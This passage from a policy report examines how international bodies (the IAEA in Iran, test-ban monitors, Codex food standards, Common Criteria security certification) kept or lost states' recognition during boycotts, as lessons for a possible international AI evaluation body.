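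The timing does not show that the report was wrong, though it makes Iran's suspicion easy to understand. Iran had owed the agency explanations since 2019, and failing to give them could be a breach whether or not it was building a bomb. Iran has a better argument about how other governments used the report, but Grossi could not control that. He could have given equal prominence to what his inspectors had not found, though this would probably not have stopped the attack.

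Iran also objects that the agency never condemned the strikes. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, wrote to Grossi in June 2025 that failing to condemn them could count as a kind of consent. Grossi has repeatedly said that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate international law. He told the Board in June 2026 that an attack on any facility was "unacceptable, a no-go, taboo", according to IAEA (2026). But these are general statements, and Iran wants him to condemn the two countries that attacked it. In 1981 the agency's members punished Israel for bombing Iraq's reactor, so Iran can reasonably say that they responded more weakly this time.

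Iran's most practical worry is that inspections could help its enemies choose targets, a concern that ABNA24's *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting* presents from Tehran's point of view. In November 2026 the US State Department offered a $20 million reward for information about Iran's nuclear work, and Iran said this might tempt inspectors to spy. Grossi replied that his staff would try to protect confidential information, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. But the United States has a seat on the Board, which receives his reports on Iran's stockpile, so a report giving the uranium's location would reveal it to Washington even if every inspector were discreet.

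Iran now argues that it does not have to accept full monitoring while under threat of attack. The agency acknowledges that the attacks created an unprecedented situation, but insists that no circumstances allow a state to suspend its safeguards agreement.

### What the inspectors can no longer see

Before June 2025 the agency inspected Iranian facilities almost every day. Its last estimate was that on 13 June Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, not far below the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons. By the agency's measure, that would be enough for ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further. The agency believes more than 200 kilograms of this uranium are at a single site, but it cannot check. It has also lost track of 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium.

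Inspectors cannot enter the damaged enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow or the bombed facilities at Isfahan. On 12 June 2025, Iran declared another enrichment plant, also at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day and they have never seen it. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that they still do not know exactly where it is.

Cooperation partly recovered in the autumn of 2025. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on inspection procedures in Cairo on 9 September, and by November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities, according to IAEA (2025). On 19 November the Russian Federation (2025) argued that nothing in Grossi's report called for a resolution. The Board passed one the next day, demanding regular reports on the uranium stockpile, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day. The Board's pressure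 may therefore have reduced the agency's access, but the agreement had not yet given inspectors access to the bombed sites.

A second war, which began on 28 February 2026, stopped all inspections until the agency returned to the undamaged Bushehr power station in early June. Later that month the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war, and Grossi said inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). By November, Iran had still opened only Bushehr to inspectors.

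On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) quotes a joint statement in which China, Russia and Iran said the decision risked "politicizing what should fundamentally remain a technical matter". Russia and China cannot veto Board decisions, but either can veto Security Council action. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, called the referral "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

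In his November report, Grossi says the agency cannot rule out that Iran has diverted nuclear material. This does not mean that Iran has diverted any. If its programme is peaceful, as Iran maintains, the boycott also prevents the agency from confirming that.

*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" on 19 November. Ten days later Eslami said that the agency could not demand inspections of threatened sites while refusing to condemn attacks on them, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). A condemnation would probably not be enough, because Iran's president had said in September that inspections must be part of a wider diplomatic agreement, and Iranian officials also want guarantees against further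 attacks. None of these conditions concerns seats on the Board, so enlarging it would not bring the inspectors back.

### The test-ban organisation

Another body in Vienna, the preparatory commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, gives states evidence without ruling on what it means. The 1996 treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. The United States and China have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, raising the number of missing ratifications to nine. The commission has nevertheless built most of a planned network of more than 300 monitoring stations. The United States has long been its largest contributor, providing money and access despite not having ratified the treaty.

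The stations detect vibrations in the ground, sound waves in the oceans and very low-pitched sounds in the air, and some collect radioactive particles and gases. They send their measurements to a data centre in Vienna. If several stations record the same vibrations, the centre compares the arrival times to work out where and when the event happened. Analysts then check the results. Every state that has signed the treaty may receive the raw data and the centre's analysis, and its own scientists can repeat the calculations. The centre can report that an event did not look like an earthquake, but under the treaty, states judge whether it was a nuclear test.

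On 3 September 2017 the network recorded a seismic event at North Korea's test site, and the organisation's final estimate of its magnitude was 6.1. Japan used that figure to raise its estimate of the explosion's power from about 120 to 160 kilotons, while South Korea, which had measured a lower magnitude, initially estimated about 50. Such estimates vary because they also depend on assumptions about the rock and the depth of the explosion. Despite their different estimates, the governments agreed that North Korea had tested a weapon. Eight days after the test, the Security Council, including Russia and China, unanimously tightened sanctions.

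This was an easy case for the organisation, because North Korea had announced the test and many seismic stations outside the network had recorded it. The agreement therefore shows that the data fit what governments already believed, but not that governments would accept the data against an ally that denied testing. Inspectors could help settle such a dispute by visiting the suspected test site, but the treaty allows this only after it enters into force.

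Sharing the data also does not stop a state from withholding its own. In August 2019, after a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test range released radiation, several Russian radioactivity monitoring stations stopped transmitting. Some later resumed and sent the missing measurements. Russia said that supplying the data was voluntary, which was easier to defend because the treaty was not in force.

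## Food limits and security certificates: standards that some states refuse

The agencies in The Hague and Vienna mainly check what governments do. An AI evaluation body would mainly test companies' products, so international arrangements for products are in some ways a closer comparison. In July 2012 the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, adopted residue limits for a livestock drug by 69 votes to 67. The European Union, China and Russia went on refusing meat that met those limits. The 36 countries in the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement accept one another's security certificates for computer products, up to an agreed level of testing. China and Russia are outside the arrangement and certify such products themselves, partly with the same criteria.

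### The experts and the voters

The drug, ractopamine, makes pigs and cattle grow faster and leaner. Traces of it stay in the meat, so exporting countries wanted an international safety limit. *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug*, from the WHO, describes how two bodies divide the work. The Joint Expert Committee on Food Additives, independent scientists convened by the WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), assesses the risk. The Commission, made up of governments, then decides whether to adopt a limit.

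The experts look for the highest dose that has no observed effect. Ractopamine can make the heart beat faster, and the main evidence was a trial in six healthy men. It found no effect at 67 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. The experts divided this figure by 50, a large safety margin that allowed for the small number of volunteers, to get an acceptable daily intake of about 1 microgram per kilogram. For a person weighing 60 kilograms, that is about 60 micrograms a day.

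3tres3's *UN food safety body sets limits on ractopamine* gives the limits as 10 micrograms per kilogram in muscle, 40 in liver and 90 in kidney. At those limits, 300 grams of pork would contain 3 micrograms of the drug, and 300 grams of kidney 27. Even with these limits, each country decides whether its farmers may use ractopamine.

The European Food Safety Authority objected in 2009 that the study behind these figures was inadequate. The expert committee's secretariat replied that the committee had relied on several studies that supported one another, according to a US paper from the American Institute in Taiwan (2012), Washington's unofficial embassy in Taipei. The Commission also asked the experts to review new data on residues in pig tissues, according to an FAO report. By 2012 the American delegation considered the science settled, except for a limit for lung, which was still pending.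 Matsuo, Minato and Shiroyama (2015) acknowledge that the scientific debate about the drug's safety was real, so the Americans were probably too quick to treat all the remaining opposition as political.

The Commission prefers to decide by consensus, and the limits had been stuck for years at the last step of its eight-step procedure. When it failed to adopt them in 2011, the Office of the US Trade Representative complained that politics should not "cloud" the decisions of a food safety authority.

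USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012) describes the vote in Rome a year later. Ghana asked for a vote, and the EU asked for a secret ballot. Members agreed to the secret ballot by 92 votes to 41, agreed to vote on the limits by 68 to 64, and adopted them by 69 to 67 with seven abstentions. If one government had switched from yes to no, the final vote would have been a tie. The secret ballot protected small countries from pressure by their trading partners, but nobody can ask the deciding governments to explain their votes.

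### What a Codex limit does in trade law

Codex standards are voluntary, but the World Trade Organization (WTO) gives them legal weight. Its agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, in force since 1995, names Codex as a source of international standards. Governments must base their food safety measures on those standards where they exist. In a case about sardines, the WTO Appellate Body repeated its earlier ruling that "based on" does not mean "conform to". A government that follows a Codex limit is presumed to comply with the agreement. One that wants stricter rules needs a scientific justification, which an exporting country can challenge.

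In 1995 Codex adopted limits for several growth hormones in beef by 33 votes to 29. The United States and Canada then challenged the EU's ban on hormone-treated beef at the WTO and won, because the EU had not based the ban on an adequate risk assessment. The panel that first heard the case declined to consider the size of the Codex majority. The EU kept its ban anyway, and in 1999 the United States and Canada imposed retaliatory tariffs.

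The vote on ractopamine therefore mattered even to governments that did not intend to follow it. Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* called it a big win for U.S., Brazilian and Canadian trade interests, because it made bans on those countries' meat easier to challenge.

Burkard (2017), in *The Ractopamine Dispute in the Codex Alimentarius Commission*, argues that the link to the WTO changed how Codex works. Codex at first resembled a club of senior food safety officials who looked for consensus. After 1995, members negotiated with possible trade disputes in mind and increasingly settled matters by majority vote. Legal force made the standards more useful to the members that supported them, but also gave opponents more reason to fight them.

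### Why the losing side refused

The EU bans the use of drugs as growth promoters and the import of meat from animals treated with them, whatever the level of residue. Its farm ministers restated this in October 2012, according to Agence Europe's *Council concerned at authorisation for Ractopamine* (2012). Neither a lower limit nor another study by the same experts would have satisfied them, because the EU objected to the practice as well as the risk. The American delegation attributed the opposition mainly to "non-scientific issues related to consumer concerns". European governments could reply that voters may reject a farming method for reasons other than food safety.

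The ministers also regretted that Codex had adopted the limits by a majority of just two votes, and described consensus as one of its fundamental principles (conclusions reproduced in 3tres3, 2012). The vote followed Codex's rules, so they were complaining about fairness and custom rather than legality.

China had stronger public-health reasons for caution. It had banned ractopamine and similar drugs after pork containing clenbuterol, a more potent relative, made many people ill. Chinese consumers also eat more offal than Americans, and offal can contain much more ractopamine than muscle. The unfinished work on lung partly supported this concern. China may also have wanted to protect its pig farmers from American competition.

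Farm Progress (2012) lists Russia among the opponents of the ractopamine limit, along with India, Turkey, Iran, Egypt and others. Russia joined the WTO in August 2012, seven weeks after the vote, which obliged it to base its food rules on Codex standards. In December it began to demand proof that imported meat was free of ractopamine. The US Congress had just passed the Magnitsky Act, which punishes Russian officials for human rights abuses, and many Americans suspected retaliation. A state can have a genuine safety objection for years and enforce it only when that is politically useful.

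### Whether the vote harmed Codex

The vote clearly made the ractopamine limit weaker evidence of international agreement. Even the American delegation, which had won, said voting should be a rare exception. Burkard fears that regular majority voting could undermine the universality of food standards and Codex's legitimacy. Lin (2013), in *Scientification of Politics or Politicization of Science*, reports serious criticism of the soundness, transparency and accountability of Codex's work more generally.

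The EU and eight other countries on the losing side recorded reservations but stayed in Codex and kept working with the majority. At the same session in Rome, the EU and the United States presented a joint paper on the shortage of money for Codex's expert committees. A year later the Commission agreed by consensus on a strategic plan for 2014–2019 and adopted several hundred provisions on additives and pesticide residues, as well as 33 other standards, according to USDA's *36th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2013). European governments had refused one result, but they need Codex standards for thousands of other products, which made a general boycott unattractive.

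Related disputes over growth promoters did more damage. When members proposed in 2012 that the experts assess zilpaterol, a similar drug, the EU and others objected that an assessment would waste time and money because the EU would block a consensus on any limit. The Americans replied that nobody should judge a substance before the experts had studied it. The FAO's legal counsel advised that Codex had normally sent drugs for assessment if they met its criteria, and the Commission did the same with zilpaterol. If the EU had prevailed, a bloc could have stopped scientists from producing evidence by announcing that it would reject their conclusion. The Commission adopted limits for zilpaterol in 2023, again by a vote.

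Codex has kept the ractopamine limit, and the EU has kept its ban. In the decade after the vote, no exporting country brought a WTO case against the bans. Taiwan changed its position and admitted American beef with residues later in 2012 and pork from January 2021. In a January 2020 trade agreement with the United States, China promised to carry out a risk assessment of the drug. By then, some of the largest American pork producers, including JBS and Tyson, had decided to stop accepting pigs fed ractopamine so they could sell to China, even though their meat was already safe under the international standard.

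### When a standard counts as international

The food safety agreement names Codex. The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade, which covers most other rules for products, also tells governments to use relevant international standards but does not list the bodies that make them. Wijkström and McDaniels (2013), in *International standards and the WTO TBT Agreement*, describe the resulting tension between a firm duty to use such standards and considerable freedom to choose among them. In November 2000 the WTO committee responsible for the agreement adopted six principles for bodies that develop international standards:

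- transparency: publish plans and drafts early enough for outsiders to comment
- openness: let the relevant bodies of all WTO members take part at every stage
- impartiality and consensus: favour no supplier, country or region, and try to reconcile conflicting views
- effectiveness and relevance: meet the needs of regulators and markets without distorting competition
- coherence: avoid duplicating or contradicting the work of other international bodies
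- development: help developing countries to take part

If China refused to attend a body that was open to every country and was drafting a standard for testing AI models, the body could still meet the principles of transparency, openness and development. It could publish its drafts, send them to Beijing, keep a seat available for China and pay for delegates from poorer countries.

The openness principle would be a problem for the body if it had excluded China. Mexico argued that the United States should have used an international fisheries agreement's definition of "dolphin-safe" tuna. The WTO Appellate Body ruled in 2012 that a standard is international only if the body approving it is open to at least all WTO members. It found that the fisheries agreement did not qualify, because new countries could join only if the existing parties agreed to invite them. Governments outside a closed group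 of friendly states therefore have no duty under the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade to use the group's test, however good the test is. The International Telecommunication Union, where Chinese institutions are helping to develop benchmarks for AI models, could more easily show that it is open.

Consensus is harder to judge. Standards organisations usually define it as the absence of sustained opposition on important points by any major interested group, so it does not require unanimity. China would certainly be such a group in AI. The drafters could argue that a state that never attends has raised no opposition for them to reconcile. China could answer that it had explained its objections publicly and the drafters had ignored them. The drafters would have a stronger case if they had collected those objections and replied to each in writing.

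WTO case law leaves open whether an international standard must be adopted by consensus. The sardine dispute began because European rules stopped Peru from selling a Pacific species as "Peruvian sardines", although a Codex standard allowed such names. The EU argued that only standards adopted by consensus count. The Appellate Body rejected this in 2002, holding that the agreement also covers standards adopted without consensus. In the tuna case ten years later, it said it did not need to decide whether an international standard must be based on consensus. A narrowly adopted AI standard might therefore have legal weight, but its opponents could still argue that it needed consensus.

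A long boycott would most damage relevance and coherence. If Chinese developers ignored a standard for frontier models, it would miss a large part of the market, and regulators elsewhere would have less reason to adopt it. If China then sponsored a competing standard in another open body, there would be two international standards with incompatible tests. Under the coherence principle, the two bodies should avoid this, but the principle gives neither a way to make the other stop.

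The judges in the tuna case also distinguished two senses in which governments can "recognise" a body's work. In the factual sense, they know that the body sets standards, and in the normative sense, they accept its work as valid. Evidence of recognition by governments and national standards bodies would help a body's case, but the judges did not require every government to approve, so China probably could not strip an AI evaluation body of its international status just by disowning it.

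Even then, a state could depart from the standard if it would be ineffective or inappropriate for achieving a legitimate aim, and the agreement lists national security among those aims. Enforcement has also weakened since December 2019, when the Appellate Body stopped hearing appeals because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. A government that loses before a panel can now often delay the ruling indefinitely by appealing to this body, which cannot hear the case. Trade law can discourage states from refusing a standard, but it depends on institutions that a major power can also boycott.

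### How a company gets a security certificate

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the Common Criteria, a method for describing and testing the security of computer products, as ISO/IEC 15408. The recognition arrangement is a separate agreement among governments about whose certificates they will accept. A country can use the criteria without joining it.

Suppose a German company wants to sell a new firewall to governments. It first writes a "security target", a document that identifies the exact version of the product, the threats it is supposed to resist and the functions that resist them. If experts have already agreed on a "protection profile", a set of requirements for firewalls in general, the company can adopt those requirements instead of writing its own.

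The company then hires a laboratory licensed by the national certifier. Its staff read the design documents and manuals, repeat some of the company's tests, devise their own and try to break into the product. How much they examine depends on the assurance level, which runs from 1 to 7. At level 2 they work mainly from a description of the design and run fairly basic attacks. From level 4 they also examine source code. A higher level means closer examination of the security claims, but those claims can still be narrow. A firewall could pass a demanding test of its password system even if nobody has tested how well it resists a flood of traffic.

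The laboratory reports to the national certifier, which in Germany is the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). BSI's staff follow the evaluation, question weak points and issue the certificate if they are satisfied. This oversight matters because the company chooses and pays the laboratory, which gives the laboratory a commercial reason to be lenient. The arrangement's website then lists the product for five years and moves it to an archive after that unless the certifier has extended the certificate.

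A security certificate records only that a laboratory tested particular claims about a particular version of a product, which may be less than buyers assume. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* warns that a certificate is not an endorsement or warranty by the Canadian certifier or any other organisation that recognises it. The certificate also does not cover later updates, which may fix faults or introduce new ones.

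### What members accept from one another

In May 2026 the arrangement had 18 members that issue certificates and 18 that only accept them, according to Onmanorama's *India assumes chair of Common Criteria Development Board (CCDB)* (2026). Accepting members, which include Ethiopia, Indonesia and Bangladesh, do not need their own laboratories or certifier. Their public buyers can use test results that would be expensive to produce at home. India has issued certificates since 2013 and now chairs the board that maintains the criteria, so the Western countries that founded the group no longer run it alone.

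Members can give up issuing certificates without leaving the arrangement or denouncing other members' certificates. Common Criteria's *News and Events* (2025) records that Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019 but still accepts other members'. Its cybersecurity agency had concluded that testing individual products was becoming less relevant to overall security and that few British companies wanted certificates. New Zealand gave up its issuing role in 2021 because Australia was doing most of the work in their joint scheme.

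Before a country can issue certificates that others must accept, experts from existing members check its certifier. They follow real evaluations from beginning to end, reading the laboratory's evidence and watching how the certifier handles problems. Members also reassess established certifiers periodically. This peer review gives a German official grounds to trust an Indian certificate without testing the product again. But the review examines how a certifier works on a few products, and could miss a government that behaved well under observation and later asked its certifier to overlook a deliberate weakness.

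The members limit what they have to accept on trust. Under rules agreed in 2014, they recognise certificates up to level 2 and checks on how the company repairs faults. They also recognise certificates based on a "collaborative" protection profile, which international groups of companies, laboratories and certifiers write for a type of product. According to Common Criteria's *Certified Products*, a certificate at level 3 or above without such a profile counts as level 2 for mutual recognition. If the German firewall passes at level 5, a Japanese buyer may read the whole report, but Japan only has to treat it as having passed at level 2.

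The older arrangement, from 2000, set the limit at level 4. BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* describes how the certifier marks each certificate to show which limit applies. The members lowered the limit because they wanted results that different laboratories could reproduce. At higher levels, results depend more on the testers' skill and judgement, so two honest laboratories can more easily disagree. A collaborative profile reduces this problem by specifying the tests in detail. Recognition under the lower limit also seldom depends on a foreign laboratory's examination of source code.

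The arrangement also has an exception for national security. A member may refuse a certificate if accepting it would conflict with its own law, in particular when the product will protect classified information. The refusal applies to that use, so a defence ministry can reject a foreign firewall's certificate for its secret network while the health ministry accepts it. The arrangement creates no enforceable legal rights. States may have been willing to join partly because they took on few obligations in the areas where they trust each other least.

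Closer allies can go further. The EU has its own certification scheme based on the Common Criteria, created under a 2024 regulation. In March 2025 the arrangement's management committee agreed procedures for running the two side by side, and Sweden's certifier, CSEC, has published an overview of those procedures. European countries can therefore accept more from one another and stay in the wider arrangement, without asking Japan or the United States to do the same.

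### Certification in China and Russia

China uses the same criteria but does not accept the certificates. Its national standard GB/T 18336 is identical to ISO/IEC 15408, according to *Update on the IT security standards in China* by atsec, a company that tests such products. A new edition took effect in November 2024, according to the catalogue entry for the State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB/T 18336.3-2024* (2024). Engineers in Beijing and Bonn can therefore describe a firewall in much the same terms, but a certificate from Bonn does not let the company sell it in China.

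Chinese law requires certain network equipment and security products to pass certification or testing before sale. Inside Privacy's *Chinese Authorities Release Catalog of Network and Cybersecurity Products* (2017) describes the first list of such products. According to the legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), if a company sells a listed product without approval, the authorities can stop the sales and confiscate the proceeds.

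The EU-funded EU SME Centre says that products that encrypt data may need a further certificate, even if encryption is not their main function. SESEC, another European advisory project, says that two Chinese agencies maintain the list of encryption products that need one. The list includes encryption chips and secure communication modules.

An operator of critical infrastructure may also have to submit a purchase to a separate cybersecurity review. SESEC's *China's Cybersecurity Review System* (2025) says the review mainly targets these operators, which are usually Chinese, but can also affect their suppliers. A foreign company may therefore lose a sale even if it holds every product certificate it needs. *How Chinese Cybersecurity Standards Impact Doing Business In China*, from the American think tank CSIS, adds that buyers often insist on standards that are officially only "recommended".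 It also warns that officials applying vague criteria may judge Chinese suppliers more secure simply because they are local and easier to control.

Beijing's distrust is partly reasonable. Canada's certifier belongs to its signals intelligence agency, and the American one is part of the National Security Agency. A Chinese official could fairly wonder whether such agencies would report every weakness they found in a product bound for China. Western governments have the same worry about Chinese and Russian certifiers, and peer review under the arrangement cannot reassure either side as long as neither examines the other's work.

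Russia adapted the criteria more freely. *Russian IT Security Certification Scheme* (Barabanov, Markov and Tsirlov, 2014) describes a system dating from 1995 in which laboratories test products, certification bodies check the results and a federal agency, FSTEC, supervises both. FSTEC translated the Common Criteria and from 2012 wrote its own protection profiles for products such as antivirus software. It also continued to search source code for undeclared functions, such as backdoors. The translation helped foreign companies. Products from McAfee and Trend Micro were the first to pass under the new rules because the companies had already prepared much of the documentation for certificates elsewhere.

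Barabanov and colleagues, who worked for NPO Echelon, one of the Russian laboratories, report that it found weaknesses in half of the products submitted under the new rules, both Russian and foreign, and that the developers fixed them all. They had an interest in showing that their work was useful, and they do not say how many of the faulty products already held a foreign certificate. But if some did, the second test improved security as well as raising the cost.

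The demand for source code made many companies uneasy. Reuters' *More Tech Giants Are Bowing to Russian Demands for Security Secrets* (2017) found that Cisco, IBM and SAP had let Russian authorities examine the code of security products. An inspector looking for deliberate backdoors might find an accidental vulnerability and pass it to Russian intelligence. Companies tried to reduce this risk by showing the code in secure rooms where nobody could copy it. Symantec withdrew because it thought one of the laboratories was not independent enough of the Russian government.

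A company selling the same firewall in Germany and China would have to plan for two certifications. It could reuse much of its security target and design documentation, translated and adapted to Chinese requirements, but it would have to pay for new tests by an approved Chinese laboratory. It would also have to check whether the encryption needed its own certificate and whether its customers had to undergo a cybersecurity review. An important update might require further work with both certifiers. If they found different faults, the company would have to decide whether to sell one corrected product everywhere or maintain two versions.

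To sell its firewall in Russia, the German company would have needed a separate FSTEC certificate. *FSTEK Certification*, by the Russian certification consultancy IBTrans, describes rules from 2018 that let a foreign company apply through a representative if it made its source code available. Many Western companies left Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and a presidential decree that May barred state bodies and operators of critical infrastructure from using security products from "unfriendly" countries from the start of 2025. Even if a German company now shared its code and passed every test, these customers would not be allowed to buy its firewall.

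## What preserved recognition across the cases

In four of the twelve refusals below, the boycotting state later resumed what it had refused to do, and in two others it partly did. In the remaining six it never did, but only the Korean armistice commission lost its main work as a result.

| Body and boycotter | What the state refused | Stated reason | What continued | Did it come back, and why? |
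|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red Cross: China and North Korea, 1952 | An inquiry into the germ-warfare charge | Political influence on the committee | Visits to prisoners in the South | No |
| Korean armistice commission: both sides, 1953–56 | Free inspection in the North, then any inspection in the South | For the UN Command, obstruction and rearmament in the North | A few officers at Panmunjom | No |
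| UN Secretary-General: Soviet Union, 1961 | Dealings with Hammarskjöld | He served the West | A single Secretary-General | Yes, after his death |
| Atomic energy agency: United States, 1982–83 | Attendance and contributions | The vote against Israel's credentials | Inspections | Yes, after an assurance about Israel |
| Atomic energy agency: Iran, since 2025 | Access to the bombed sites | Bias, and no condemnation of the attackers | Inspections at Bushehr | Partly, at undamaged sites |
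| Chemical weapons organisation: Assad's Syria | Entry for the team that named perpetrators | Weak evidence gathered from a distance | Membership, without a vote from 2021 | Yes, under a new government |
| Chemical weapons organisation: Russia, since 2018 | Findings against Syrian forces | Naming perpetrators exceeded the mandate | Membership and laboratory tests | No |
| Test-ban monitors: Russia, 2019 | Data from several stations | Supplying data was voluntary | The rest of the network | Partly, as some stations resumed |
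| Codex: EU, China and Russia, since 2012 | The limits for one livestock drug | Consumer concerns, safety and a two-vote majority | Work on other food standards | No |
| Common Criteria arrangement: China and Russia | Foreign security certificates | Both insist on tests of their own | Recognition among 36 members | No |
| UN AI panel: United States, 2026 | Approval of its members | Overreach by the UN | The panel's work, with two Americans | No |
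| Britain's AI Security Institute: United States, 2026 | Early access to American models | American officials should check them first | Tests of open-weight models | Yes, after British lobbying |

None of the four full returns followed a change in the body's methods or membership rules. The Soviet Union returned after a new Secretary-General was appointed, the United States after it received an assurance about Israel, and Syria after rebels overthrew its government. Good procedures may still have kept other states from joining a boycott, but these cases give little reason to expect that redesigning a board would bring a boycotting state back.

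The table probably makes international bodies look more durable than they are. Historians and journalists write mostly about famous disputes at organisations that lasted, and seldom about a body that a great power stopped before it hired any staff. Two failures that did leave records are the five-country inquiry that the General Assembly approved in 1953, which never began, and the Joint Investigative Mechanism in Syria, which closed after a Russian veto.

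With so few cases, a general claim is easier to refute than to establish, since one counterexample is enough to refute it. A feature counts here as necessary only if every body that kept the acceptance of most states had it, and as sufficient only if no state boycotted a body that had it.

### Legal mandates

A binding legal mandate is neither necessary nor sufficient for recognition. Members of the Common Criteria arrangement accept one another's certificates although the arrangement gives them no enforceable rights, and the test-ban monitors work under a treaty that is not in force. But Iran has shut inspectors out of sites that its safeguards agreement obliges it to open.

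Who could end the mandate mattered more. Russia could veto the renewal of the Joint Investigative Mechanism, but it could not stop the chemical weapons organisation's members from giving similar work to the organisation's staff. In Korea, each side could stop inspections on its own territory. No boycotter could close any of the bodies that kept working. This is partly obvious, since a body will not last long after falling out with an opponent that can close it, but the founders of the Korean commission and the Mechanism took that risk.

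Formal rules also give less protection than independence in practice. *Making International Institutions Work* (Lall, 2023) compared 54 international institutions using performance ratings by donor governments. It measured their formal independence from member states by their official rules, and their independence in practice by a survey of their staff. An increase of one standard deviation in independence in practice was associated with a rise in average rating from the middle of the ranking to the 74th percentile. The same increase in formal independence was associated with a rise only to the 52nd.

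Two UN food agencies, the World Food Programme and the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), both include almost every state and have executive bodies drawn from about a quarter of their members. Each had about 4,000 staff. Yet in an earlier article, *Beyond Institutional Design*, Lall found that the World Food Programme had the eighth-best rating of 50 organisations and the FAO the fifth-worst.

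Donors may rate an institution highly because it shares their priorities, and a body that performs well can still face a boycott. Good ratings may also help an institution gain independence, but Lall still found a strong effect of independence on performance after allowing for this statistically. He also found that institutions that monitor whether states comply with agreed policies, as inspectors do, tended to have less independence in practice, although the link was no longer statistically significant once he controlled for other differences.

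### Balanced composition

The Red Cross kept its role under the Geneva Conventions with an all-Swiss governing committee, so a body does not need balanced membership to be recognised. Balance was also not enough to prevent a boycott. North Korea obstructed the Korean commission, which had two members from each side, and refused the inquiry proposed in 1953, which had none from either superpower.

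Guaranteed seats for the most advanced nuclear states may have helped keep Washington and Moscow in the atomic energy agency, although they did not prevent the American boycott. But such privileges can reduce public trust. Tana Johnson's study *Guilt by association* found that organisations seem less legitimate when they give major states such as the United States and Russia a special say (cited in Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019, *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*).

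Dellmuth and her colleagues also ran an experiment in late 2016 with about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Some participants read a one-sentence description of how the UN or the International Monetary Fund (IMF) worked or what it achieved, then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10. The others rated it without reading a description. The researchers wrote descriptions that were favourable but not necessarily true.

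| What the sentence described | Rise in confidence, in points |
|---|---|
| Benefits for democracy within countries | 0.53 |
| Efficient decisions | 0.46 |
| Open decision-making | 0.43 |
| Equal sharing of benefits | 0.38 |
| Effective problem-solving | 0.37 |
| An equal say for members | 0.26 |

Each effect was modest. The largest was about as large as the ordinary difference in confidence between the UN Security Council and the IMF. An equal say, the quality closest to balanced composition, had the smallest effect. When Dellmuth and colleagues looked separately at security, economic and climate bodies, an equal say had no statistically significant effect for any of them, though the smaller samples made effects harder to detect. Open decision-making had a significant effect for both security and economic bodies.

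Including a rival's representative in an international body may even reduce trust in it. In *Erosion of International Organizations' Legitimacy under Superpower Rivalry*, Han and Li (2024) described an imaginary lawsuit to 1,451 Americans in August 2020. In the scenario, the judges of the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, split seven to seven, and the court's president cast the deciding vote against the United States. Participants who learned that the president was Chinese rated the court's legitimacy 7.4 points lower, on a 100-point scale, than those not told the president's nationality.

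A president from Russia, Japan, Jamaica, Uganda or Britain made no measurable difference, but each of these results rests on few people because the researchers divided one group of participants among the five countries. When they repeated the experiment with 659 Americans in April 2021, a Chinese president caused about the same drop as before. In Britain, where participants read that their own country had lost, the president's nationality had no effect. Han and Li conclude that rivalry between superpowers matters more than general dislike of China. They also caution that a Chinese judge who breaks a tie against the United States is a much stronger provocation than a Chinese member of an ordinary board.

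Governments, not the participants in these experiments, decided whether to pay dues or admit inspectors in the cases above. Public opinion could hardly have forced Assad or North Korea's leaders to change course. In a democracy, public distrust might make a boycott easier to defend, but neither experiment measures this.

Invented details can also distort respondents' answers. In *The elusive sources of legitimacy beliefs*, a study of how non-governmental organisations judge election observers, respondents preferred other non-governmental organisations when the observers were hypothetical, but well-known intergovernmental organisations when the observers were real.

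### Consent, checks and verdicts

The Red Cross asks for consent and normally reports in confidence, but North Korea still did not answer its telegrams. The chemical weapons investigators did neither when investigating Syria. They published findings against Assad's forces without being allowed into the country, and most of the member states that voted in 2021 supported penalties based on their work. Confidentiality also matters less to a government that, like Iran, expects its enemy to see the information anyway.

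Methods that outsiders can check did not settle the disputes either. Russia's laboratories earn top grades in the chemical weapons organisation's tests, yet Russia still rejects the findings on Syria. Recognition does not always require such methods, since outsiders can seldom check what Red Cross delegates report. But checkable methods can narrow a dispute. Russia and Syria concentrated on who had collected the samples and how, and had less to say about the laboratory results. Joseph Needham's commission in Korea lacked this protection because he could not prove where its plague samples had come from.

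Syria is the clearest case of a body gaining access because it avoided verdicts. Assad's government let the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission, which could not name culprits, work in Douma, but it never admitted the OPCW team that could. The government and the organisation were the same in both cases, so the difference in mandate probably explains much of the difference in access. Still, avoiding verdicts was not necessary for wider cooperation, since the OPCW kept that of almost all its members after it began to name perpetrators. Nor was it enough to win the support of the United States, which voted against a UN panel that is not even allowed to recommend policy.

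### Money and usefulness

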